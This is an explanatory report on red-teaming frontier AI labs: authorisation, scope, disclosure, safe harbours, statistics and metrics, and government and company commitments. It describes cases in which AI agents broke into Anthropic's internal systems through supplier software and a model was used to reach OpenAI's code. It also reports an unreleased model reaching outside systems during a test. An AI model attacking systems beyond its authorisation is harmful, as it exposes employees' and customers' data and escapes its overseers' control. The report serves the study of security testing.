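An attack on a lab is authorised only if the lab has agreed to it. Without that agreement, even a skilled, discreet and independent red team can commit a crime by attacking. A lab can give permission by signing a contract with a security firm or by running a bug bounty, which extends permission to strangers it has never vetted. Permission covers only particular systems and actions, so a test can start with permission and then go beyond it. In October 2026, Anthropic accused the security startup Cathedral of doing this.

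### Where permission comes from

Most red teams work under a contract that names the systems, dates and methods. The rules of engagement add the details, and the testers can ask about anything unclear before they start.

**A bug bounty** gives permission to anyone who follows its published rules. Its scope sets which systems outsiders may test and what kinds of faults they may look for. OpenAI welcomes reports from "hackers acting in good faith" but refers them to a separate page for the detailed rules. Its security bounty covers its own infrastructure and products, according to OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*. The scope can change. At first, the bounty covered cloud resources, plugins and connections to other companies' services, but not faults in the language models themselves, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. In March 2026, OpenAI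 opened a second bounty for safety and abuse problems, including some that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

**A legal power** lets a government act without the owner's agreement. The main American computer crime law exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and British agencies can obtain warrants to interfere with equipment. These powers exist for investigations and intelligence work, so an agency that wanted to test a lab's defences would normally still ask the lab for permission.

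Without any of these, an attack is probably illegal. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally entering a computer without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to open. A tester with a valid account can therefore break the law by entering a part of the system that is off limits. Victims with large enough losses can sue, and states also have computer crime laws.

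Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, people commit an offence if they make a computer do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. They can go to prison for up to two years even if the attempt fails, and good motives are no defence.

Breaking a bounty's rules is not always a crime. If the rules ask for a report within a day and the tester takes a week, the lab may refuse to pay, but it did permit the access. Attacking a system outside the scope is more serious because the lab never permitted that access. Anthropic made both kinds of complaint about Cathedral.

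### The Cathedral case

Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the American cost-cutting office once run by Elon Musk, founded Cathedral in 2026. The Washington Post reported the case on 26 October after reviewing a draft of the startup's report. The news site Ifeng (凤凰网) published a detailed summary of the Post's article in Chinese, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

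Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Cathedral then turned to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for tasks such as administration and sales. Cathedral says its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's internal systems through this software in less than 12 hours.

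Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, replied that the hack had taken "several days", according to *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026). His figure and Cathedral's could both be right if only his included the failed attempts.

Cathedral's agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). These systems held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. This is reassuring about the weights but less so about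 algorithmic insights, which staff may well discuss in meetings and on Slack.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, and that Anthropic cut off the access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). "Some" suggests the monitoring did not flag everything. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

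The two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Graham called its approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in other companies' products. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. It had reported its findings through Anthropic's programme and warned the suppliers, whom it did not name publicly.

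They also disagree about what the findings mean. Cathedral's draft describes a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences of America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. A senior Trump administration official was alarmed and told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

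The Post asked Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. According to Ifeng, Stamos thought the researchers had found a major problem. He said every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside applications to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

Stamos's view supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaws, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules. Outsiders would need both companies' logs to judge that. Neither company is neutral. Cathedral sells security, and its customers include at least three federal agencies. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic was 24 days from listing its shares.

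News reports differ on whether the test was authorised. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says it took place under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme, while *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) calls it unauthorised access. Each may be right about part of the test. The bounty permitted attempts on Anthropic's own software within its scope, but Anthropic says it did not permit the route that worked. In its reported statements, Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules but did not accuse it of breaking the law.

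On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would work "alongside our teams to challenge our defenses". Cathedral had the same staff and skills as a week earlier, but it would have OpenAI's agreement before attacking the lab.

### Whether a lab can permit an attack on its supplier

A lab can usually permit attacks only on what it controls. Under the British act, consent counts only if it comes from somebody entitled to control the access in question. A lab can let a tester read its own records on a supplier's service, but it has no right to let the tester break into the supplier's servers, where other customers may also keep their data. If Anthropic's suppliers ran the affected software on their own machines, Anthropic could not have authorised all of Cathedral's attack.

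The imagined lab would need permission from several different people.

| What the red team wants to test | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Software on the lab's own machines | The lab, within the terms of the software licence |
| The lab's accounts and settings on a supplier's service | The lab, if the supplier's terms allow testing |
| The supplier's service itself | The supplier |
| The data-centre building | The company that controls the building, and the lab |
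| An employee's own phone or home network | The employee |

OpenAI faced the same problem a few weeks before Anthropic. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Claude Opus 5 to take over several OpenAI employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository, according to The Hacker News (2026). They started with a flaw in software from another company, Discourse, that runs OpenAI's public help forum. They reported the flaws, and Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later.

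OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 but said the award was for "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". This distinction is sensible because it rewards useful work without claiming a right to approve attacks on somebody else's software. But the payment was small compared with OpenAI's top reward, which has been at least $100,000 since March 2025. If researchers expect little credit for attacks that pass through a supplier, they may look only for flaws in the lab's own software, although real attackers will use either route.

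A lab can lawfully test such routes by including its own side of each connection in the bounty, such as the access it has given a supplier's application. It can also ask suppliers for permission in advance. Amazon's cloud business, for example, lets customers run many kinds of security test on the systems they rent without asking each time. When the imagined lab renews a supplier's contract, it could ask for a similar clause and a separate copy of the service to test.

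Researchers can also study a product without touching live systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes how staff at the firm Alt Security used controlled experiments to find dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The staff did not report any breach of Anthropic itself. Such experiments can show that a product is weak, but not how much damage an attacker could do at a particular lab.

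AI agents make it harder to keep a test within what was authorised. Models have entered real companies' systems during tests. An agent testing a lab may likewise enter a supplier's systems before anyone notices, and the people running it will be held responsible.

Unclear permission can also put testers in jail. In 2019, Iowa's judicial branch hired the security company Coalfire to test courthouse security. On the night of 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for the police. They showed a letter of authorisation, but the sheriff said the state had no right to let anybody break into the building, which the county owned. He arrested both men, and prosecutors charged them with burglary.

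State officials said they had not expected anybody to force their way into a building, and the paperwork was inconsistent about when the testers could work. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. Six years later, the county agreed to pay the two testers $600,000.

A lab that rents space in a data centre could easily repeat Iowa's mistake. Its executives might sign the letter while the guards work for a landlord who has never heard of the test. Before the red team approaches the building, the lab needs the landlord's signature and a contact there who will answer the phone at night.

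### How much data a tester may view

Testers need evidence that a flaw is serious, because a lab may not believe it until somebody has exploited the flaw. But the people whose data the testers open have usually not agreed to this. Anthropic's employees and customers did not consent to a startup using their salary information and contact details in a test.

A good proof therefore reveals as little as possible. Hacktron proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's code and then stopped. This was enough to show that an attacker could reach the code, so the researchers didn't have to copy it. Some attacks still can't be proved without seeing something private. Hacktron went through real employees' accounts to reach the code, and CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that the researchers retrieved information about where OpenAI stored and managed its source code.

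A lab can reduce this problem by planting fake data for testers to find. Suppose the imagined lab keeps the pay records of its 800 employees on a supplier's service. It could add an invented employee whose record contains a secret code, and tell testers to look for that record. A tester could then prove access by sending back the code, without reading a real person's salary. The code would not show whether the 800 real records could be read too, but the tester could report how many records were listed without opening them.

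Keeping an honest log matters even more than taking a small sample. If a tester opens ten files in a folder of 5,000 and can show which ten, the lab has to warn only the people in those files. If the tester's account is incomplete and the lab's own records can't fill the gaps, the lab has to treat all 5,000 as exposed. Anthropic's complaint about undisclosed activity is therefore serious, if correct, even if Cathedral is right that it looked at very little. The ECB makes bank red teams log everything, and a bounty could require the same.

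### When a tester may publish

A contracted red team normally shares its findings only with the lab. Bounty hunters have more freedom, but if they publish too early they may lose the reward or breach the rules they accepted. OpenAI (2025) asks people who find flaws in its products to keep the details private until it has fixed the flaws, and then to agree a timetable for disclosure.

The drawback is that the company decides when it has finished with a report. In *URGENT*, published in July 2026, the independent researcher Adam Uzonyi described waiting for OpenAI's approval to publish a case study of a possible leak of data between ChatGPT users. OpenAI had accepted his report and paid $2,000, but it was still analysing the case after the fix. He wrote that until it finished, he could say publicly only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". This is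 one person's account, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the delay.

OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* lets it, in certain circumstances, inform authorities or the public without the software maker's consent. This is reasonable because the maker might ignore a private report. A lab might ignore one too, so outsiders need a similar way to publish eventually.

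Many researchers solve this with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to produce a fix before it publishes the details. A fixed deadline suits an ordinary software flaw better than a weakness in a model, which may have no known repair. Even ordinary repairs can fall behind when researchers find many flaws. The makers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed in late November. Alt Security told Matthews about them without publishing the details, which alerted customers to the problem without telling attackers much about how to exploit it.

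Cathedral's findings became public less than four weeks after it reported them to Anthropic. Anthropic had closed the routes by then, and Cathedral kept the suppliers' names secret, so the publicity probably gave attackers little help. But it embarrassed Anthropic shortly before its share sale and advertised Cathedral's services. A bounty's rules should set a date after which testers may publish, so that neither side can time publication to suit its business.

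### Protection for testers who act in good faith

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects testers from punishment if they meet certain conditions. Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers work done solely to test for or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. But it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a future administration could withdraw it.

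In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed further protections for AI research. They were mainly concerned with people who test models for harmful answers. These testers often have to break a developer's terms of service, and some fear being sued or losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows the rules for disclosure, and not to suspend the accounts of people who do it. More than 100 people signed an open letter in support.

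One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers once caught. Longpre and colleagues would judge people by their conduct, such as whether they reported the flaw and avoided harm. That works for a court or a company reviewing an account months later, but a blue team has to decide within minutes. A spy and a bounty hunter may look identical in the logs, so the lab should block both and work out afterwards which is which. It can make this easier by asking testers to register and mark their traffic.

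A company's promise also binds only that company. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published standard safe harbour wording for AI research. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and agrees not to sue. The wording covers only systems the company owns or controls, so it would not have protected Cathedral from Anthropic's suppliers.

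A law can protect testers even when the owner has not agreed to the test. Portugal adopted such a law in December 2025. Researchers there escape punishment if they do no more than necessary to find a flaw, report it at once to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and seek no gain beyond their normal pay. They must also delete any data within ten days of the flaw being fixed. That month, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said his government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws within certain limits.

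The argument against such laws is that they encourage strangers to probe systems whose owners may have good reasons to refuse, such as a training cluster that a careless test could interrupt. AI agents add to this worry because they now let one person test thousands of systems at once. Portugal's law addresses part of it by excluding disruptive methods. The law also excludes phishing and other ways of deceiving staff, so a red team would still need a contract to test a lab's employees.

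## What a successful or failed attack proves

If a red team gets a dummy weights file out of the lab, at least one route for theft exists, and the lab can close it. If the red team fails, the lab may have good defences, but the team may also have lacked skill or time, or the rules of the exercise may have forbidden the route a real thief would take.

A successful attack proves only that one route worked for that team, with the access it was given, on that day. One success in one attempt is compatible with a chance of success as low as 5%, and it doesn't show how many other routes exist. The lab can still act on the result without knowing either number.

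### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose every attempt on a lab has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make *n* straight failures less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Failures in a row | Highest success chance per attempt still compatible with them |
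|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A lab that has stopped all 20 attempts to break in still can't rule out a chance of success as high as 14% per attempt. The true chance could be zero, but at 14%, an attacker who tried five times would have a 53% chance of getting in at least once.

Few labs will collect 20 full-scale results. A European bank test takes fourteen months, and 20 exercises of that length run one after another would take about 23 years. AI models can produce results faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy range was $168 a run, so 299 attempts would cost about $50,000.

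However, the calculation assumes independent attempts, and real attempts rarely are. A red team learns from its first failure, and defenders who notice an attack become more alert. Attempts by the same people or the same model also share blind spots. Suppose the imagined lab has a fault that only someone familiar with a particular piece of scheduling software would recognise. A model without that knowledge could fail 299 times even if an attacker who has it could succeed on the first try. The 299 failures may be little better evidence about that attacker than a single failure, which leaves the limit near 95%.

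A new attacker may also have unknown techniques, be more patient or be willing to bribe staff. The lab also changes after the test as it hires people and installs software. The table therefore describes what would happen if similar testers attacked the same lab again.

### Why an attempt failed

The reason for a failure can be more informative than the failure itself. In 2022 CISA spent three months testing a large organisation that runs critical infrastructure. Its red team tried to reach two sensitive systems and reached neither, but the reasons that CISA (2023) gives are very different:

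- At the first system, the team ran out of time. It had a plan that it considered viable.
- At the second, one attempt failed for reasons the team never established.
- Another attempt at the second system failed because the login asked for a further proof of identity. The team had no time left to look for a way round it.

Only the last failure is direct evidence that a defence worked. Readers told only that the red team "did not reach its objectives" would have given the organisation credit for all three failures. A lab's red team should therefore record why it abandoned each route, and say so when it doesn't know.

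### Measures of detection and response

Five measures give a fuller picture than "won" or "lost".

| Measure | Definition | What the report should state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reached | Whether the red team obtained the agreed result | The access it was given and the methods it could not use |
| Time to detection | Time from the red team's first action until a defender recognises an attack | Whether there was an earlier alert that nobody read |
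| Time to containment | Time from the first action until the red team can do nothing more | Whether the defenders removed all of its access or only part |
| Share of actions noticed | Actions that defenders noticed, divided by all actions on an agreed list | Who or what noticed each one |
| Flaws still open at retest | Reported flaws that testers can still exploit when they return, divided by all reported flaws | Whether the testers tried variations of the original attack |

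Some organisations measure containment from the moment of detection, which gives a shorter time, so a report should say where its clock starts.

CISA's 2022 test shows what the fourth measure can add. After the secret phase, the red team carried out 13 actions that it wanted the defenders to notice. Ten of them, including sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, produced no reported reaction. The defenders responded to one of the other three by isolating and examining a machine, antivirus software removed a malicious file in another, and four ordinary employees reported the third, a simulated ransomware attack.

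Two organisations that CISA tested in 2026 differed in how quickly they responded to an attack. CISA tested them at the same time with nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the red team deceived staff and got into workstations at both. Defenders at the water utility isolated the three affected workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Defenders at the government organisation received alerts about the attack, but thousands of false alarms hid them and the defenders did not respond.

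The utility then gave the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. From there the team reached sensitive business systems, and the defenders caught it again only when it approached the network that controls physical equipment. The red team reached sensitive systems at both organisations, so they would look much alike by the first measure alone, even though the utility had already stopped the attack once.

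Whether 20 minutes is fast enough depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an intruder at the imagined lab can send out 100 megabytes a second. The two-terabyte weights file would take about five and a half hours to send, so defenders who cut the connection after 20 minutes would lose 6% of it. The intruder could send the two-page description of a training method in less than a second. A lab can protect its weights by responding quickly, but to protect its algorithmic insights it has to keep intruders from reaching them at all.

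Time to detection can be hard to establish. When CISA tested a federal agency in 2023, the security team did not detect the intrusion in five months. Yet according to CISA, some of the agency's system administrators had spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on their machines without telling the security team. The red team watched them investigate and moved its software elsewhere. Analysts later misjudged the timeline because they trusted file dates that the red team had altered. A lab's control team should therefore calculate times from the red team's log, and count an attack as detected only when somebody who can respond knows of it.

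### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) criticised the way companies and governments were promoting AI red-teaming as security theatre, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper reviewed six early exercises, five of them tests that companies ran on their own models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The sixth was the public event at DEF CON.

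The exercises had little in common. Some organisers ran one round, while others used the first results to choose what to test next. Aims ranged from specific national security risks to "harmful" behaviour in general. Examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found were public for only three of the six exercises, and the full set of 38,961 attacks was public for only one. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what their expert teams cost.

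Feffer and colleagues objected to treating red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI when nobody had agreed what a test must include or what its organisers must report. They did not conclude that the tests were useless, and they accepted that companies might be using them well in private.

The six cases are old and concerned models' answers, but the objection also applies to attacks on labs. A lab that announces "outside experts red-teamed our infrastructure" could be describing six people working for three months or one person working for an afternoon.

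Later work has mostly accepted the criticism and tried to improve the practice. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" unless the organisation tracks the problems it finds, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. By their standard, even a successful break-in can be performative if the organisation leaves the route open. Anusha Sinha, who co-wrote the 2024 review, later argued in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI testers should adopt cybersecurity practices. Standards are developing more slowly, and the specification for top-tier red-teaming in *AI Security Priorities* was still a proposal in 2026.

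Some recent reports disclose much more than the early ones did. AISI, for example, published the number, length and cost of its Zero Energy runs and disclosed its own setup error, so outsiders can judge what the test showed.

A lab has good reason to hide the route to its weights, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a demanding test from an easy one. Feffer and colleagues suggest asking whether the testers' resources match those of the adversary, whether they had a time limit, who will see the report and who must carry out the repairs. A lab could answer all of these questions without describing any route. For example, it could disclose that six testers had twelve weeks and a contractor's account, and did not attack suppliers. This would be of little use to a thief, but a customer or regulator could learn a good deal from it about how demanding the test was.

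### Easy tests and rehearsed defences

A lab can pass a test by hiring a red team that can't succeed, and a time limit can have the same effect even when nobody intends it. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with little time kept returning to subjects on which the model failed easily and left harder ones alone. A network team with two weeks might likewise spend them on the imagined lab's public website and never reach the training cluster. CISA's team ran out of time after three months. A red team should report how many working days it spent and whether it stopped because it ran out of ideas or out of time.

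Narrow permissions can rule out a red team's most promising routes. In the 2023 test, CISA's red team went from the federal agency into partner organisations' networks through connections the partners trusted. CISA says that regular assessments rarely examine such paths, partly because different organisations own the networks and legal agreements hinder testing. A lab may have sensible reasons for excluding each of its suppliers, its buildings and deception of staff, but if the red team then fails, the lab learns nothing about those three routes.

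**Tuning the defences to the test** is harder to notice because the results appear to improve. The federal agency's defenders had become used to detecting the methods of its own red team. CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all of their detection. The defenders found one of its tools and wrote a rule to search for more. The rule found several similar copies but none of the other six kinds of control software the team was using.

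A lab that attacks itself every week with the same AI model could quickly end up with defenders who recognise that model's attacks but miss others. In the joint phase of its 2023 test, CISA withheld the names of its files and the machines it had entered, so the defenders had to learn to recognise an attacker's behaviour. A lab could also save some attacks for the retest. If the blue team noticed nine out of ten rehearsed actions but only two out of ten new ones, it would mostly have learned to recognise the rehearsed ones.

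An exercise can make an organisation less secure. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a later assessment in which the red team got in through something that another company's testers had left behind. The defenders saw early signs of the intrusion but were slow to act on them.

### Whether repeated exercises improve defence

American nuclear power plants have held mock attacks for decades. The attackers use simulated weapons and try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop them. At first, the attackers often won. By 1998, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tested 57 plants, and 27 (47%) had failed (Lyman, 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*). The 27 plants failed even though their owners had strengthened security before the tests.

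Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, is a persistent critic of the NRC, but he writes that performance has "improved significantly" since then, with about 5% to 10% of plants failing each year. The NRC's own figures are consistent with this. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a nuclear fuel facility, and rates 30 as effective, one as marginal and two (6%) as ineffective. Between 2018 and 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with never more than two in a year and no clear trend.

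A fall from 47% to under 10% is too large to be chance, but the exercises were not the only cause. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required plants to defend against a larger attacking force, so their owners had to strengthen security anyway. The larger force should also have made the tests harder, making the improvement more impressive. The grading changed too: in the 1990s a plant failed if it could not stop the attackers from reaching their objective, whereas an exercise is now rated ineffective if the plant does not show that it can carry out its approved protective strategy. The record therefore supports only the conclusion that plants got much better at stopping mock attacks during a period of regular tests and stricter rules.

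The mock attackers follow the NRC's official description of the threat, so the result also applies only to that kind of attacker. Lyman points out that the NRC never required plants to defend against aircraft or drones. A plant could therefore pass every exercise and have no defence against either. The exercises don't measure everyday alertness, because inspectors first tour the site and discuss possible attacks with the plant, and a separate group of guards then takes part while the normal guards protect the site.

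The NRC can declare an exercise indeterminate if something unusual distorted the outcome, such as when guards win by using methods outside the plant's strategy. The equivalent at the imagined lab would be an engineer who happened to be working late and unplugged the right machine. The lab would have kept its file but learned little about its defences. The NRC's ratings of its findings are less helpful. All eight ineffective exercises led to findings that it rated "Green", meaning very low security significance, so a reader who saw only those ratings would not know that anything had gone badly wrong.

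Future figures will be harder to compare with past ones. The NRC plans to stop running the exercises after 2028 and instead observe one that each plant conducts itself. Its staff had recommended a programme with two exercises, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* argues that the wider changes to security inspections keep the same basic goals with about half the resources. Lyman thinks plants that run their own tests have too many opportunities to help the defenders win. If fewer plants fail after 2028, outsiders won't know whether the guards have improved or the attacks have become easier.

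CISA's published assessments are more detailed but can't show a trend. Four of its advisories describe five organisations, each assessed once. Most of the organisations asked for the test, so they may not be typical.

An organisation that CISA tested in 2022 already held regular penetration tests and acted on the findings. CISA's team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses, and it could not crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts it tried, which are accounts used by software instead of people. But the organisation missed most of what the team did once inside. Its earlier tests had apparently improved its outer defences much more than its monitoring.

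At the federal agency, weekly meetings between attackers and defenders led to measurably faster responses to known techniques. The agency also removed more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary. CISA reports no formal retest, so it isn't clear how the agency would do against another unfamiliar attacker.

Nobody has published results from a series of exercises against the same AI lab, or against several labs with the same measures. The public evidence consists of single cases, such as Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems, that differ too much in target, access and rules to combine.

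Even if six labs each began holding one full exercise a year now, they would need more than nine years to build a record matching the 57 plants tested by 1998. They could learn sooner by recording times and shares as well as wins, because one exercise with 13 listed actions gives 13 observations of the defenders, although these are not fully independent. Publishing such a record need not help attackers. The NRC, for example, publishes the number of exercises and their grades but keeps the details of each plant's weaknesses in a separate, nonpublic document.

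## Government programmes, company commitments and legal duties

A regulator requires American nuclear plants to hold mock attacks, but frontier AI labs still largely decide for themselves whether to undergo them and who learns the results. Two published plans would have the American government organise mock attacks on the labs. Companies have also made security commitments in their safety policies, and laws in Europe and California now give some of those commitments legal force.

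### Two plans for an American programme

Miyazono and Banerjee and Aarne both take Eligible Receiver 97 as their model, but their programmes would start at very different speeds.

| | Miyazono | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|
| Who would run it | A new AI Security Office under the Departments of Defense and Commerce | The Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies |
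| First stage | A scheduled exercise on day 150 and a budget review on day 180 | A pilot with one or two companies that volunteer |
| Later stages | A programme of several years costing billions of dollars, if Congress agrees | Two or three more volunteers in year two, possibly compulsory for some developers by year three |
| Results | Classified surveys of attack and defence methods, with public summaries by day 180 | Classified results, with anonymised lessons for the participating companies |

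Under Miyazono's plan, the two departments would supply $250 million by day 30. On day 60 the office would give fourteen red and blue teams $10 million each, with two for each of seven tasks. It would also make three awards of $15 million each for secure computing clusters and prototype data centres at SL4. These seventeen awards total $185 million, about three-quarters of the budget. Only two of the fourteen teams, with $20 million between them, would try to get into labs' systems and reach the weights. Four teams would share $40 million for surveys of known and theoretical methods, which seems a lot for desk research.

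The pilot's schedule is very tight. It lasts less than 26 weeks, and a European bank spends 24 weeks just preparing for one test. In that time the office would also have to open, hire staff and get a director confirmed by the Senate. Miyazono anticipates some of this delay and would let the deputy directors choose an interim director and use a faster form of government contract.

A deputy director from DARPA, the American military research agency, would run the red and blue teams, and another from NIST would deal with the labs. A committee of three officials from the Defense Department, NIST and the White House would meet quarterly, so perhaps twice during the pilot, to vote on budget changes and new projects. The Defense Department's inspector general could audit the office, and Congress would receive a classified report every year.

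This is a fairly complete plan for supervising the office, but it gives nobody the power to make a lab take part. Miyazono wants to improve security without regulating the labs, and expects them to cooperate as long as the work does not slow them down. A lab would have three months between the awards and the exercise to agree on what two outside teams may attack, and its lawyers could easily take that long.

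Banerjee and Aarne would use the pilot to settle procedures and build trust. By year three, testing could become compulsory for frontier developers that hold federal contracts above a certain value or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Their description of the programme gives no price.

The contract rule might miss a lab whose models the government uses every day if it counted only direct contracts. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) points out that American agencies can already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through government-approved cloud services. The developers can sell this way without applying the full set of government security controls to the systems on which they build the models.

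Anonymising lessons may not hide their source at first. If only two companies take part in the pilot, each will know that any lesson it doesn't recognise came from the other. The companies might also worry that competition law forbids them to share what they learn. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to state explicitly that labs may share information about attacks such as data poisoning, because existing legal protections may not cover such sharing.

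Both plans were proposals when published, and it is unclear whether any agency has since taken up either. Miyazono presents the pilot as an extension of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for testing AI systems for security vulnerabilities. That general aim concerns systems and does not commit anyone to red-team a lab.

The government could start without creating a new office. The NSA and CISA already have red teams that test defence contractors or operators of critical infrastructure free of charge, and Mitch and colleagues suggest offering this service to AI labs. However, these teams have long been short of staff, and CISA's red teams lost people in early 2025. Labs may also fear that a government team will learn their secrets or give regulators a reason to intervene. Mitch and colleagues suggest beginning with a purple team exercise, partly to build trust.

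Of the two larger plans, Banerjee and Aarne's sets a more realistic pace for an activity that no government has publicly tried on a frontier lab, while Miyazono's proposes adequate funding. A government could combine them by running well-funded exercises at one or two willing labs in the first year.

### What companies promise

Many AI companies publish a safety policy that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and how they would then protect it. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eleven of those policies covered the security of model weights. Clear commitments to let somebody attack the company to test that security are much harder to find.

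OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the laws in California and Europe. Eleven pages deal with assessing and reducing risks, mostly from models, and two with security. The company describes several ways to test a model before release, including attacks by human experts and evaluations by outsiders. On its own defences, OpenAI writes that "independent assessments validate effectiveness". It does not say there who the assessors are, how often they test the defences or whether they try to break in.

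The framework also cites ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, an outside auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Both are useful, but they are closer to an audit than to a simulated attack.

OpenAI also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework's security appendix for consisting mostly of principles and themes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company was preparing another version after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

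Anthropic has been more specific about simulated attacks on itself, but in a plan it labelled non-binding. In October 2024 it described working with outside red teams and penetration testers, who would simulate disgruntled insiders and compromised software suppliers. It also planned to test the security of its buildings, sweep them for listening devices and plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. Anthropic (2026) still includes the plan in its policy's history, but the plan does not specify how often the simulated attacks would happen or commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

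Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed a great deal since then, and reached version 3.4 in July. The company now publishes a list of safety goals and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its released models. Outside reviewers examine some of the reports. Since April, an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. That makes the reviewers more independent, but they judge the company's account of its risks without running the tests a red team would use to check it.

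Many other announcements about outside testing concern models. British government testers have worked for months on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the abilities of its Astra model. System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, also describe a model's behaviour, abilities and risks. Customers cannot learn from any of this whether a thief could copy the weights. METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's internal monitoring is a rare case in which outsiders examined a lab's own systems and the public learned the results.

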